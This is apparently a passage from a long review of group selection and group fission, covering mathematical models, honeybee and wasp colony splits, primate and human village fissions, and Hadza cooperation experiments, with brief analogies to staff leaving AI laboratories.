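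Goodnight also lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, on organisms from flour beetles to chickens, all of which found a significant response. In one, he selected among communities of two flour beetle species for traits such as population size. The selected communities diverged, but when he separated the species, the differences disappeared. Pairing each selected species with an unselected partner restored the response in emigration rate but not in population size. These group traits therefore depended on how the members affected one another, which the simple addition in the C/B condition leaves out. The experimenters decided which groups reproduced, so these studies show that groups can respond to selection but not how strong group selection is in nature.

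In most models, the selfish type eventually drives out the cooperative one, and once everybody is the same, sampling can no longer make groups differ. Powers and colleagues simulated two types that compete more strongly with their own kind than with each other, so neither disappears. Random grouping then kept producing some variance, and group selection had a measurable effect over a much wider range of group sizes.

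Coexistence keeps the total variance from disappearing, so the same F gives more variance between groups, but it doesn't raise F itself, which is still about 1/n for random groups of n. Cooperators in that model also benefit from their own cooperation, which makes the trait easier to maintain than one with a net cost. For a trait with a net cost, random fission is still a weak source of variation between groups unless they have a long time to drift apart.

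### When neighbouring groups compete

New groups often settle near their parent groups, so a cooperative group tends to have cooperative neighbours, which are hard to outcompete. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, because competition between similar groups offsets some or all of the gain from cooperation.

Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, compare two versions of a model in which groups form a ring. In both, cooperative groups are more likely to reproduce, and a group reproduces by making an exact copy of itself. In the global version, the copy can displace any group on the ring. In the local version, it usually displaces one of its parent's neighbours. Under global competition, cooperation has the advantage if:

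b/c > K(1 − R)/[1 + (n − 1)R]

R measures how much more alike two members of a group are than two random members of the population, and K depends on the group size and on how often individuals reproduce relative to how often groups do. If there are many groups, local competition changes the formula mainly by subtracting nR₁ from the denominator, where R₁ is the similarity between members of neighbouring groups.

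In groups of ten with an R of 0.3 and an R₁ of 0.2, the denominator falls from 3.7 to 1.7, so cooperation needs more than twice the benefit. Local competition also raises R a little, which offsets part of this increase, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that it never offsets all of it when there are more than three groups. With two or three groups, every group is next to every other, so the versions are identical.

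Researchers often measure F in the field and compare it with C/B, a comparison that assumes groups compete globally. If groups compete mostly with their neighbours, this makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is.

Similar individuals can avoid some of this competition by moving away together, which biologists call budding. Andy Gardner and Stuart West found in 2006 that budding favours altruism, because members of a bud keep helping one another but escape competition with the similar individuals they left behind. A founding team that leaves a company together resembles a bud, although it may still compete with its old employer for customers and staff.

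The 2026 model from Ispolatov and colleagues starts from conditions less favourable to cooperation, because cooperating lowers the payoff of groups as well as individuals. A thousand groups on a ring play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, a game in which helping always lowers the helper's own payoff but everybody does better if everybody helps. Cooperating lowers a group's payoff by up to 1 and benefits its neighbours by up to 2.5. If groups interacted with the whole population instead of their neighbours, cooperation would lose out among both individuals and groups.

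Whether cooperation survives on the ring depends on which groups split and which die. If a high-scoring group splits and its daughter replaces a random neighbour, cooperation disappears, even with very unlike daughters and no selection inside groups. If the daughter replaces the worse-performing neighbour, cooperation persists across a range of conditions. It also persists if a group dies at random and the better-performing neighbour splits to fill the gap. Cooperation therefore needs selection between neighbours, but not across the whole population. In an example on a square grid, average cooperation settled at 0.59, and at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

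These results are compatible with those of Akdeniz and van Veelen. In both models, replacing a random neighbour is bad for cooperation. Ispolatov and colleagues add a form of local competition in which the weaker neighbour is replaced.

One laboratory's caution lowers a risk that all laboratories face, so it also benefits rivals, as cooperation does in this model. But AI companies compete for much the same customers and researchers wherever they are, so their competition is closer to global. By the model's logic, competition both within and between laboratories would then make caution less common, unless caution also gave the cautious laboratory a benefit that its rivals didn't share.

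### Migration between groups

Even a strongly sorted split may not matter for long if people keep moving between the groups. In the model of Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, chance makes groups differ and random migration makes them alike. When the two forces balance, F is approximately:

F = 1/(1 + 2M)

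With one migrant per group in each generation (M = 1), F is 0.33, and with ten it is 0.05, whatever the size of the group. If benefits simply add up, ten migrants are enough to stop any trait from spreading if its benefit is less than about 21 times its cost.

Schonmann and colleagues argue that benefits often don't simply add up. In their model, groups face the same task repeatedly. Individuals with the trait cooperate the first time but continue only if enough of the group cooperated in the previous round. They lose little among selfish individuals, because they soon stop cooperating, and gain a lot in the few groups where many of them happen to be together. If cooperation produces three times what the cooperator gives up, their approximation for large groups and weak selection puts the required F at 0.33 for one round, but about 0.18 for ten rounds, 0.11 for a hundred and 0.07 for a thousand.

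This is a strong reply for traits that people can switch off when others don't reciprocate. It wouldn't help someone who took the same costly precautions whatever their colleagues did.

Migration in the model is also completely random, which Schonmann and colleagues describe as a worst case. Groups can select newcomers, and similar individuals can move together. Movement between companies could even increase F if careful people went to careful employers and careless people went elsewhere.

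### The same process as kin selection

Some biologists object that group selection adds nothing to kin selection, the theory that altruism spreads because it helps relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. W. D. Hamilton developed the theory in the 1960s and expressed it in what is now called Hamilton's rule, under which altruism spreads when its cost divided by its benefit is less than r, the relatedness between giver and recipient. This r is unrelated to the r that controls fission above.

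This has the same form as C/B < F. Relatedness here measures how much more likely an altruist's companions are to be altruists than a selfish individual's companions are. Schonmann and colleagues find that, with additive benefits, their condition is identical to Hamilton's rule, with F as the relatedness. Goodnight argues that what Hamilton called relatedness is more generally the proportion of variance that lies between groups, which processes other than kinship can increase. Colleagues who sort themselves by safety commitment would therefore count as related in that trait, even with no recent ancestor in common.

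Group and kin selection are therefore two ways to account for the same change, and neither disproves the other when both describe it correctly. Akdeniz and van Veelen use kin selection methods to calculate the conditions for their group selection model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) attributes some of the wider confusion about levels of selection to people mixing up four separate questions.

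The choice between the kin and group approaches still matters in practice. Schonmann and colleagues report that one widely used method of analysing kin selection gives wrong answers in some realistic situations, and they combine the two approaches to avoid these errors. The group approach is more convenient for a split between colleagues because it relates what happened in the split directly to F.

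### Chance among a few groups

The C/B condition describes what happens on average. When there are only a few groups, the outcome may be very different, because a single failure can remove a large share of the groups that have the trait.

The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, gives the size of this effect. Suppose that there are m groups, each uniform, and k of them have the trait. At each step one group splits into two identical daughters, and then a random group disappears. Groups with the trait are 1 + s times as likely to split as the others, so s is their advantage. The chance that they eventually replace all the others is:

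[1 − (1 + s)⁻ᵏ]/[1 − (1 + s)⁻ᵐ]

If half the groups have the trait at the start, their chance of taking over is as follows:

| Number of groups | Advantage of 1% | Advantage of 10% | Advantage of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| 100 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one of m groups has the trait and the trait gives no advantage, that group has a 1/m chance of taking over. An advantage starts to change that chance substantially when it exceeds roughly 1/m. With a 1% advantage, one group in ten has a 10.5% chance of taking over instead of 10%, while one group in a thousand has a 1% chance instead of 0.1%.

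The same effect explains the n/m term in Traulsen and Nowak's condition, which we can rearrange as (b − c)m > cn. Selection influences a contest's outcome more when there are more contestants. The advantage of altruistic groups therefore counts in proportion to the number of groups, m, and the disadvantage of altruists inside a group counts in proportion to its size, n. This makes a few large groups, such as the leading AI laboratories, the least favourable arrangement for altruism.

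Luck also affects which groups exist at the start. In *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019), a mathematical model that treats random variation in group reproduction as negligible, the crucial quantity is the share of wholly cooperative groups that form early on. That share will be close to its expected value when there are many groups, but when there are only five, having one fewer founded by committed people lowers it by 20 percentage points.

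## Colony fission in social insects

Honeybee colonies reproduce by splitting. Researchers can use genetic tests to identify each worker's father and so measure how strongly a split sorts the colony, whereas in a model of fission the modeller chooses the strength of sorting.

### How colonies split

A honeybee colony has a queen, who lays almost all the eggs, and thousands of workers, who are her daughters. When the colony splits, the old queen flies off with a swarm of workers, and one of her daughters becomes queen of the workers that remain in the nest. About an hour before the swarm leaves, a few dozen bees start signalling by pressing against other bees while making a high-pitched sound (Rangel, 2010). After leaving the nest, the swarm clusters on a branch while it looks for a new home. Estimates of the swarm's share of the workers range from two-thirds (Rangel, 2010) to three-quarters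 (*Cryptic “royal” subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies*).

Several daughter queens begin to emerge shortly after the first swarm, or prime swarm, has left, and one or more of them may then leave too, each with a smaller afterswarm (Beekman, Calis and colleagues, 2002, *When do honey bee guards reject their former nestmates after swarming?*).

Bee Culture's *A Closer Look* gives an average of 11,800 bees for 126 swarms. If a swarm of that size contains two-thirds of the workers, the whole colony has about 17,700. If a colony that large split at random, the expected F would be only 0.00006, so the swarm and the nest would have almost exactly the same mix of workers.

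Army ants also reproduce by fission, with the workers dividing between two queens. *Evolution of thorax architecture in ant castes* lists three genera of army ants that do this. In many other ants, including the common genera *Lasius* and *Formica*, a young queen founds a colony alone. She seals herself in a chamber and raises her first workers from her body reserves. All the workers are her offspring, so there is no existing workforce to sort.

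A colony that reproduces by fission needs very few new queens, because each needs a large share of the workers. Boulay (2009) reports that queens make up about 0.01% of the female brood in honeybees and 0.001% in the army ant *Eciton burchellii*. In theoretical models, 14 to 20% of female larvae would become queens if they controlled their own development.

The share of workers that leave when a colony splits seems to follow the workers' genetic interests. Rangel, Reeve and Seeley (2013), in *Optimal colony fissioning in social insects*, modelled the share that should leave if kin selection has shaped the workers' behaviour, and their prediction matched the share in real swarms. This match doesn't show which workers leave.

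### Full sisters and half-sisters

A honeybee queen mates with an average of 12 males, according to *Strength surpasses relatedness*, so her workers belong to many father lines. Workers in the same line are full sisters, and those in different lines are half-sisters.

Full sisters are unusually close relatives in bees. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. Full sisters therefore share everything they inherit from their father and, on average, half of what they inherit from their mother, which gives them a relatedness of 0.75. Half-sisters with the same mother but different fathers have a relatedness of 0.25. A worker's relatedness to her mother is 0.5.

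These differences could give workers a reason to sort themselves. A worker who leaves in the prime swarm serves her mother (relatedness 0.5), while one who stays serves either a full sister (0.75) or a half-sister (0.25). If workers could recognise their own line and acted on it, full sisters of the new queen would tend to stay and half-sisters would tend to leave.

Even perfect sorting of this kind would not produce a nest of full sisters. Suppose that a colony has 12 lines of equal size, two-thirds of the workers leave, and every full sister of the one new queen stays. The full sisters are a twelfth of the original colony, so they make up a quarter of the workers that stay. Sorting raises the average relatedness between these workers and their queen from 0.29 to 0.375. F for membership in the queen's line is 0.18, which is modest but about 3,000 times the value expected from a random split.

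### Tests in honeybee swarms

Getz, Brückner and Parisian (1982), in *Kin structure and the swarming behavior of the honey bee Apis mellifera*, studied two colonies that each contained two father lines, distinguishable by colour. The lines divided unevenly between the swarm and the nest, as they might if workers sorted themselves by kinship. Getz and Smith (1983), in *Genetic kin recognition*, reported that honeybees can tell full sisters from half-sisters, which made such sorting more plausible.

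Genetic tests later let researchers study colonies with a natural number of fathers. In *Lack of kin recognition in swarming honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Kryger and Moritz (1997) used DNA fingerprinting on two colonies, one with 21 father lines and the other with 24. They compared the mix of lines in each colony before it swarmed with the mix in the prime swarm and the afterswarm.

Both swarms differed significantly from the original colony in their mix of worker lines, so some lines were more likely to leave than others. But the two swarms did not differ significantly from each other, although the prime swarm followed the workers' mother and the afterswarm followed a sister. If workers had preferred full-sister queens, the afterswarm should have contained more of its queen's own line. Kryger and Moritz estimated that kin recognition had an average effect of less than 2% in the afterswarms.

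The splits were therefore assortative, since a worker's line affected her chance of leaving, but workers did not sort themselves by relatedness to a queen. The difference could have come from something else that varied between lines, such as how readily workers respond to the signals before a swarm.

Kryger and Moritz argue that kin recognition could not affect the prime swarm, because every worker is equally related to the mother queen. This overlooks that workers can also stay in the nest and serve a new queen. A worker's relatedness to the new queen depends on whether they share a father, so the new queen's full sisters have more reason to stay than her half sisters.

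In *No intracolonial nepotism during colony fissioning in honey bees*, Rangel, Mattila and Seeley (2009) tested whether workers favour their full sisters when a colony splits. They studied three colonies that had swarmed, using genetic paternity analysis to identify the fathers of the developing queens and of samples of workers that had left or stayed. If workers favoured full sisters, those that shared a father with a developing queen in the nest should have been more likely to stay. The researchers found no evidence of this.

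The disagreement with the earlier work is partly about how to interpret an uneven split. Rangel and colleagues consider the 1982 result inconclusive. If a colony has only two lines and one is generally readier to leave, the split can look like a preference for kin. The genes that change a bee's colour might also affect its behaviour. When a colony has many lines and the queens' fathers are known, researchers can check whether the lines that stay are the ones that share a father with a queen. Colonies with only two lines are also unusual, and workers might tell two lines apart more easily than twenty.

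The two DNA studies cover only five colonies between them, so they could have missed a weak preference for kin, but they make strong sorting unlikely. Later in swarming, after the prime swarm has left, workers keep some young queens confined to their cells. *Absence of nepotism toward imprisoned young queens during swarming* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004) examined how workers treated these queens. Some lines took part more than others, but the study found no favouritism towards full sisters.

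### Stingless bees, ants and wasps

In stingless bees, a tropical group related to honeybees, sorting by father is usually impossible. *Mate number kin selection and social conflicts* (Peters, 1999) reports that queens mate with only one male, so all the workers in a colony are full sisters. When a colony splits, the daughter queen leaves and the mother keeps the nest, the reverse of what happens in honeybees.

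*The Evolution of Extreme Polyandry in Social Insects* describes how army ant queens mate with many males. As in honeybees, the workers in a colony therefore belong to different father lines. They also divide between queens when the colony splits, so army ants are a good test of whether the honeybee results hold more widely.

Colonies with several egg-laying queens should give workers even more opportunity to favour close kin, because some workers are only distantly related. *Lack of kin discrimination during wasp colony fission* (1998) tested this in *Parachartergus*, a tropical wasp whose colonies contain many queens, using microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA whose length varies between individuals. It found that workers did not sort themselves by kinship when colonies split. *Absence of within-colony kin discrimination behavioural interactions of swarm-founding wasps*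 (Strassmann, Klingler and colleagues, 1997) also found no favouritism in the everyday behaviour of the same kind of wasp.

Many ants also live in colonies with several queens, but most tests of favouritism in ants concern how workers treat eggs and larvae rather than how colonies split. Holzer (2006) points out in *Sham nepotism in ants* that if some queens' eggs survive better than others', researchers may wrongly conclude that workers are helping their relatives.

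The Australian paper wasp *Ropalidia plebeiana* is an exception. Its colonies hang side by side in dense clusters and die out each autumn, but mated females survive the winter. In spring, groups of these females, called foundresses, return to an old comb and often cut it into pieces, which become separate colonies.

Tsuchida, Ishiguro and colleagues (2022), in *Nepotistic colony fission in dense colony aggregations of an Australian paper wasp*, followed 16 groups that divided into 37 new colonies. They used microsatellites to measure relatedness among foundresses from the same old comb. Average relatedness was 0.326 between foundresses that ended up in the same new colony and 0.107 between those that ended up in different ones. If the groups had split without regard to kinship, the two figures would have been about equal.

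Tsuchida and colleagues conclude that the foundresses recognise their kin. But sisters might also stay together because they are familiar with one another or settle on the same part of the comb, since more than half of the marked foundresses seen again had returned to the comb where they were born. Either way, the new colonies would differ, much as the new groups do when some primate groups and human villages split along family lines.

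### Why honeybee workers might not sort themselves

Workers may be unable to recognise their own line reliably. *Strength surpasses relatedness* notes that honeybee lines differ in the waxy body chemicals that insects use as scents, but workers may find these measurable differences hard to use in a crowded nest. *Weak patriline effects are present in the cuticular hydrocarbon profiles* found slight differences between father lines of the ant *Formica exsecta* when the ants were kept alone, but these disappeared inside the colony. When a prime swarm leaves, workers also have to judge queens that have not yet emerged from their cells.

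Even perfect recognition might bring workers little benefit. A colony usually rears several young queens, and a worker cannot know which one will inherit the nest. If x is the chance that the winner is her full sister, her expected relatedness to the winner is:

0.75x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 + 0.5x

This exceeds her relatedness of 0.5 to her mother only if x is greater than one half. If five queens from different lines have equal chances, a full sister of one of them has an expected relatedness of just 0.35 to the winner. On relatedness alone, she would do better to leave with her mother. (The full calculation would also depend on each colony's chances of survival and how much an extra worker would help it.)

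Sorting could also make the colony less effective. Workers from different lines tend to take up different tasks, so a group with fewer lines might be short of workers for some jobs. Only about 20% of new colonies around Ithaca, New York, grow fast enough to survive their first winter, so they have little margin for a poorly balanced workforce. Châline and colleagues suggest that this kind of loss of effectiveness, together with mistakes in recognising kin, makes natural selection for favouritism weak.

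Paper wasps have more to gain from sorting themselves than honeybees do, because the groups that Tsuchida and colleagues followed averaged only 17 foundresses before they divided, and any of these females might become a queen or spend her life helping another. Employees at an AI laboratory can also sort themselves more easily than honeybees can, because they can ask their colleagues what they think and usually know who will lead the new company.

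### The queen and her mates

Honeybee colonies still come to differ after a split, because summer workers live for only a few weeks and the workers that replace them are all daughters of their colony's queen.

The old queen still carries sperm from the males she mated with when she was young, so her new workers in the swarm have the same fathers as her earlier ones, whichever workers left with her. In the old nest, the daughter queen mates with different males, and her offspring gradually replace the workers that stayed. The old nest therefore changes more genetically than the swarm, even though the swarm is the daughter group.

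This change can be measured as a drop in relatedness between the two colonies. Just after a random split, a bee in the swarm and a bee in the nest are as closely related, on average, as two bees in the same group. If 12 males fathered equal shares of the workers, this average relatedness is 0.29. Once all the old workers have died, it is still 0.29 within each colony but only 0.15 between them, because the bees in the nest are now nieces of the bees in the swarm.

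The same arithmetic applies across a large population. If a queen mates with k unrelated males who father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness among her workers is:

0.25 + 0.5/k

For an inherited trait in which the effects of different genes add up, this is also the value of F across colonies. It is 0.75 if each queen mates once and 0.29 if she mates with 12 males. The lower value is about the same as in the invented laboratory when all ten leavers are committed to safety, but in bees it arises without any sorting of workers.

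Groups can therefore reproduce by fission and differ enough for selection to act between them, even when each split divides the existing members almost at random. This depends on all later members descending from one female and her mates. No one at a company produces all the later members in this way, though a founder who controls hiring may come closest.

Because the queen matters so much, a bias in the choice of larvae to raise as queens would have more lasting effects than a bias in the mix of workers that leave. Most evidence comes from emergencies, when a colony suddenly loses its queen and has to raise another. Sagili, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Honey bees consider larval nutritional status rather than genetic relatedness*, deprived some young larvae of food for four hours and then let workers choose which larvae to raise as queens. The workers chose by nutrition, and relatedness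 did not explain their choices. *Cryptic “royal” subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies* reports that emergency queens come unusually often from some father lines, but argues that workers have little opportunity to bias the choice of queens during swarming.

Colonies can also diverge without any genetic change. *Influence of Queen and Diet on Nestmate Recognition* (2009) describes experiments on an ant that reproduces by fission. When researchers separated nestmates into groups with and without the mother queen, the groups' scents differed within five days. The groups became steadily more aggressive towards each other, and by day 20 they could no longer be reunited. Different diets also caused aggression between groups that had no queen.

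In honeybees, the change of queen affects how cooperative the remaining workers are. Before the split, workers raise their mother's offspring, to which they are related by an average of 0.29. Afterwards, those that stay in the nest raise their sister's offspring, and their average relatedness falls to 0.15. *Swarming Generates Rebel Workers in Honeybees* reports that larvae exposed to signs of this coming change develop into workers that put more effort into their own reproduction and less into helping the queen.

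## Troops, villages and hunter-gatherer camps

When a honeybee colony splits, the workers divide with little regard to kinship, but monkeys and people often leave a group with their relatives. This is called lineal fission, and it makes the daughter groups differ in any trait that runs in families, even if nobody considers the trait when deciding whom to follow.

### What families add to chance

Suppose that each family in a group leaves or stays as a whole, and that chance decides which families go. If each family has c members with an average relatedness of r, the expected F for an inherited trait in a large group of N members is about:

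F = [1 + (c − 1)r]/N

If r is 0, the expected F is close to the benchmark for a random split. If r is 1, every family is uniform and F is c/N, much as for the uniform teams in the invented laboratory. A village of 150 with extended families of 15 and an average relatedness of 0.25 has an expected F of 4.5/150, or 0.03, which is about four and a half times the random value. Larger or more closely related families raise F further.

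*Models for lineal effects in rhesus group fissions*, by Ober and Chepkosade, provides a direct test using three splits in the rhesus monkey colony on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. It compares the daughter groups on three inherited protein markers and calculates FST, geneticists' name for F when it describes gene frequencies. The values varied widely between markers. Overall, they were higher than simple models of random fission predict, and on average they fitted models of lineal fission well.

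The wide variation is unsurprising because each marker gives only one comparison between two daughter groups per split. Three splits and three markers are enough to show that the splitting was probably not purely random, but too few to estimate precisely how strongly rhesus families tend to stay together.

Some primate groups divide differently. Feder, Strum and Silk (2025), in *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons*, distinguish splits that begin when females compete for food from those that begin when males compete for mates. In species with large groups built around female kin, the first kind often follows maternal family lines. Grooming becomes more cliquish, the cliques start to use separate areas, and eventually the group splits. In the second kind, a male often leaves with a few females, and male baboons sometimes herd females away from their mothers and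 sisters. Both kinds can occur in the same population, as they have among Formosan macaques.

### How a baboon group formed

Feder, Strum and Silk closely followed the split of one baboon group on the Laikipia Plateau in Kenya. Between November 2013 and December 2017, observers watched 31 females and 21 males for more than 14,000 periods of 15 minutes each, and noted who groomed whom and who attacked whom.

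The split began when Yohan, a high-ranking male, left the group he was born in for a neighbouring one. Three females moved with him in January 2015. Two of them went home after five months, but they rejoined him that autumn with three more females. In May 2016, Yohan and five of these six females left the neighbouring group and formed their own.

Grooming between females matched the eventual groups much better than the groups they were living in. Among pairs that groomed at all, those that eventually split apart groomed about 40% less than those that stayed together. Once Feder and colleagues accounted for where two females would end up, whether they currently lived together did not help predict their grooming. The females who followed Yohan seldom groomed their hosts, even while sharing a group with them.

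The difference in grooming did not clearly widen as the split approached, so the baboons seem to have divided along existing friendships. In Sueur and Maire's model, by contrast, the animals start with equal ties.

Kinship shaped these friendships. Among females from the original group, pairs who stayed together had about four times the odds of being maternal relatives as pairs who separated. Yohan also mattered. He had fathered six of the seven dependent young whose mothers left and none of the eleven whose mothers stayed. Most of the females who left belonged to one maternal family, so they could follow him without leaving their relatives.

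Because both ties point the same way, a single split can't show which mattered more. Eviction seems an unlikely cause of the split. Fighting between females nearly doubled in the original group during the first wave of departures, but the females who left were not attacked more than those who stayed.

### Yanomamö villages

The best-known evidence in humans comes from the Yanomamö (or Yanomama), who live on the border between Venezuela and Brazil. They clear and plant gardens in the forest, so their villages are not a direct guide to how foragers live.

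Neel and Ward (1970), in *Village and Tribal Genetic Distances among American Indians*, used six inherited blood characteristics to compare seven Yanomamö villages, seven villages of the neighbouring Makiritare and 12 tribes from Central and South America. The average genetic distance between villages was 85 to 90% of the distance between tribes, so two villages of the same people could differ almost as much as two separate peoples. A later comparison of four South American peoples, *Multiple-locus departures from panmictic equilibrium within and between village gene pools* (1983), also found that the small communities of traditional gardeners were far from a single, randomly mating population.

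Smouse, Vitzthum and Neel (1981), in *The impact of random and lineal fission on the genetic divergence of small human groups*, set out two possible sources of these distances. Gene frequencies drift by chance in any small village over the generations, and villages may also split non-randomly. Either process could make neighbouring villages genetically distant, so genealogies are needed to distinguish the two. From the 1960s, James Neel and his colleagues used family trees and ethnographic accounts to argue that Yanomamö villages split along family lines, especially lines of male descent.

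According to Guyon and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that lineal fission reduces a group's effective population size four times as much as random fission. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. A founding party of 60 relatives would then be about as unrepresentative of its village as 15 people chosen at random. The formula above gives the same effect for families of 13 with a relatedness of 0.25.

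Human communities split mainly because of internal political conflict, and less often because resources are scarce. Members of the resulting groups are usually more closely related to each other than members of the original community were. A quarrel can therefore cause a split without determining who joins which side, because many people will side with their family whatever the quarrel is about.

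But kinship does not always determine how groups split. *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?* (Guyon, Heyer and Chaix, 2025) draws on an older contrast among patrilineal societies, in which children belong to their father's group. Groups among the Tiv and Tallensi in Africa regularly divide along lines of male descent, while splits among the Chimbu and Huli in the New Guinea highlands are rarer and don't follow those lines. People there may instead gather around a "big man", a leader who earned his influence in his own lifetime.

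Guyon, Heyer and Chaix treat this second kind of split as random, which is reasonable for a study of paternal genes. The split may not be random for other traits, because a big man's followers may share his ambitions or his view of the quarrel.

### Lineal fission and the Y chromosome

A man inherits his Y chromosome almost unchanged from his father. Men in the same male line therefore have nearly identical Y chromosomes, like a team whose members all share a trait (r close to 1), so lineal fission should affect this chromosome most.

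Genetic studies have found that the effective number of men fell sharply in many parts of the world around 3,000 to 5,000 years ago, by common estimates, while the effective number of women kept growing. One explanation was that warfare between patrilineal clans wiped out whole male lines. Guyon and colleagues simulated a peaceful alternative in 2024.

Their population of 1,500 lived in five villages, each with three patrilineal groups of 100 people. Women moved between villages more than men did. A group that exceeded 150 members split either at random or along male lines, if at least three generations had passed since its last split. In some versions, groups also grew at different rates, and daughter groups inherited their parent's rate with some variation. The researchers based these differences on records of real descent groups that did not mention warfare between the groups. In other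 versions, violence killed 15% of men each generation and hit small groups hardest.

The table shows how many times smaller the effective number of men within villages became after 100 generations.

| How groups split | Groups equally successful | Groups equally successful, with violence | Groups differ in success, no violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Along male lines | 1.3 | 8.0 | 21.1 |

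When groups were equally successful and there was no violence, the type of split made no difference. Lineal fission puts similar Y chromosomes together, so a group that dies out is more likely to have the only copies of its Y chromosomes. But these Y chromosomes aren't lost until a group dies out, and only about 25 groups died out over 100 generations when success was equal, compared with about 100 when it varied.

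The Y chromosomes in these simulations did not affect success (β was zero). They became common or rare because of the groups they happened to be in.

The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. Researchers estimate past numbers of men from the DNA of living people. When Guyon and colleagues applied such a method to DNA from simulations in which groups differed in success, the effective number of men fell by a factor of 2.8 with lineal splits and 1.6 with random ones. In real populations, the average fall was by a factor of about 3.5. The simulated fall within villages was notably smaller when just 2% of men moved to another village each generation.

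The 2025 study simulated the patterns that different kinship systems would leave in ancient cemeteries and compared them with DNA from Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe. Most of the sites fit societies in which women moved to their partner's home. They do not support the common claim that descent was patrilineal, because men who stay where they were born will be related even without formal male lineages. The simulations of lineal fission still show its possible effects, but its role in the loss of Europe's male lines is uncertain.

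### Why forager camps are different

Kin sorting depends on relatives already living together, but in many hunter-gatherer societies relatives make up only a small part of a camp.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are the best-studied case here. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30, usually made up of several unrelated families. A whole camp moves every four to eight weeks, generally to find food. Camps can merge or divide, and anyone can leave for another camp at any time. Moving is easy because people own little.

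Most of these changes are migration, although some are true fissions. On average, a Hadza man lives with 1.4 close relatives (parents, children, brothers and sisters), and a woman with 1.9. In a camp of 30, that is about one campmate in 20 for a man and one in 15 for a woman. In 2011, Kim Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern across hunter-gatherer societies, with close relatives making up less than 10% of the people in residential camps.

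Hadza camps contain few relatives and people move between them often, so we might expect the camps to be nearly alike in how cooperative their members are. Researchers tested this with honey, a favourite Hadza food.

### The honey game

*Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment run in 17 camps in 2010. Researchers gave each of 205 adults four straws of honey, and each person decided in private how many to keep and how many to put in a box for the whole camp. The researchers added three straws for every one in the box and later divided the total equally among the players.

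Each straw a player gives becomes four, so the camp as a whole does best if everybody gives everything. But in a camp with 12 players, a person who gives one straw gets back only a third of a straw, so each player does best by giving nothing. On average, people gave slightly more than half of their straws.

To see whether generous people lived together, the researchers shuffled the donations among the players 1,000 times, keeping camp sizes the same. Donations varied more between the real camps than between the shuffled ones, and less within the real camps than within the shuffled ones. Chance would produce a result this strong about 1 time in 100.

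Apicella and colleagues also asked the players whom they would like to live with next, and let them give three more straws of honey to campmates. Generous people were no more popular than others by either measure. But people who put similar amounts in the box were more likely to name each other or give each other honey. For each extra straw a person put in the box, the recipients of their honey put in 0.21 more on average, and the people they wanted to live with put in 0.13 more.

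The similarity between friends remained after Apicella and colleagues allowed for differences between camps, so conditions in each camp alone did not explain it. They suggested two explanations. Cooperative people might choose one another and leave the others to live together, or people might become more or less generous in response to their companions. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations from a single visit, because both would lead friends and campmates to behave alike.

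### Four visits over six years

*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) combined the 2010 results with those from return visits in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The four visits covered 56 camps and 383 people, of whom 137 played at least twice. Kristopher Smith's dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (2019), contains the full analysis.

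| Year | Players | F for honey given |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 191 | 0.26 |
| 2013 | 99 | 0.33 |
| 2014 | 170 | 0.24 |
| 2016 | 127 | 0.39 |

Differences between camps therefore accounted for about a quarter to two-fifths of the variation in giving. According to Smith, these figures are higher than those for genetic differences between nations and closer to estimates of cultural differences between populations.

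Chance accounts for part of each figure, because the camps had only about ten players each. For 191 people in 17 camps, the formula for random groups gives an expected F of 16/190, or 0.08. The expected value would be somewhat higher in this analysis, which counts every camp equally, because small camps vary more. But in all four years, the observed F was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled values.

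The camps stayed sorted even though, on average, only 21.9% of a person's campmates on one visit still lived with them on the next. F exceeded its chance level by about 0.2 on average. If everyone had a fixed level of generosity and moved without regard to it, one round of this much mixing would have cut that excess to about 0.04. Something must have kept renewing the differences between camps.

### Do people choose cooperative companions?

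Generous people could have sorted themselves into the same camps only if their generosity lasted. Smith compared what people gave on consecutive visits, using 143 pairs of results, and found no relationship. Giving one more straw than someone else on one visit predicted giving 0.00 more on the next (95% margin of error about ±0.18). People also did not consistently give more or less than their campmates.

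The correlation between a person's giving on two visits was zero, which is hard to reconcile with sorting by a stable trait. Beyond chance, differences between camps accounted for about 0.2 of the variation in giving. If sorting alone explained those differences, stable differences between people would have to account for at least as much of the variation, and the correlation would be at least 0.2. It would be higher unless the sorting was perfect, because some of the stable differences would remain within camps. The upper end of the observed correlation's margin of error is slightly below 0.2.

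People's later movements also show no sign of sorting. Smith listed every possible pair of players on each of the first three visits and checked which pairs shared a camp on the next visit. Of 21,086 pairs, 789 did. Two people who had given similar amounts were no more likely to live together later than two who had not, but having lived together before raised the odds of doing so again by 44%. Generous people kept no more of their old campmates than others did, and if anything kept slightly fewer.

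The Hadza do have preferences about whom they live with, but these depend little on generosity. In another part of the dissertation, 94 people ranked their campmates by character and ability. They largely agreed that generosity and hard work make a good person, but disagreed about which campmates were generous or honest. They agreed more about who worked hard and who hunted well. When asked whom they would like to live with, they showed only a weak preference for people of good character and a stronger one for good hunters.

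Smith suggests that strong norms of sharing may explain this. If everyone is expected to share, what someone can bring home may matter more than how willing they are to share it. People may also struggle to choose generous companions when they can't agree on who is generous.

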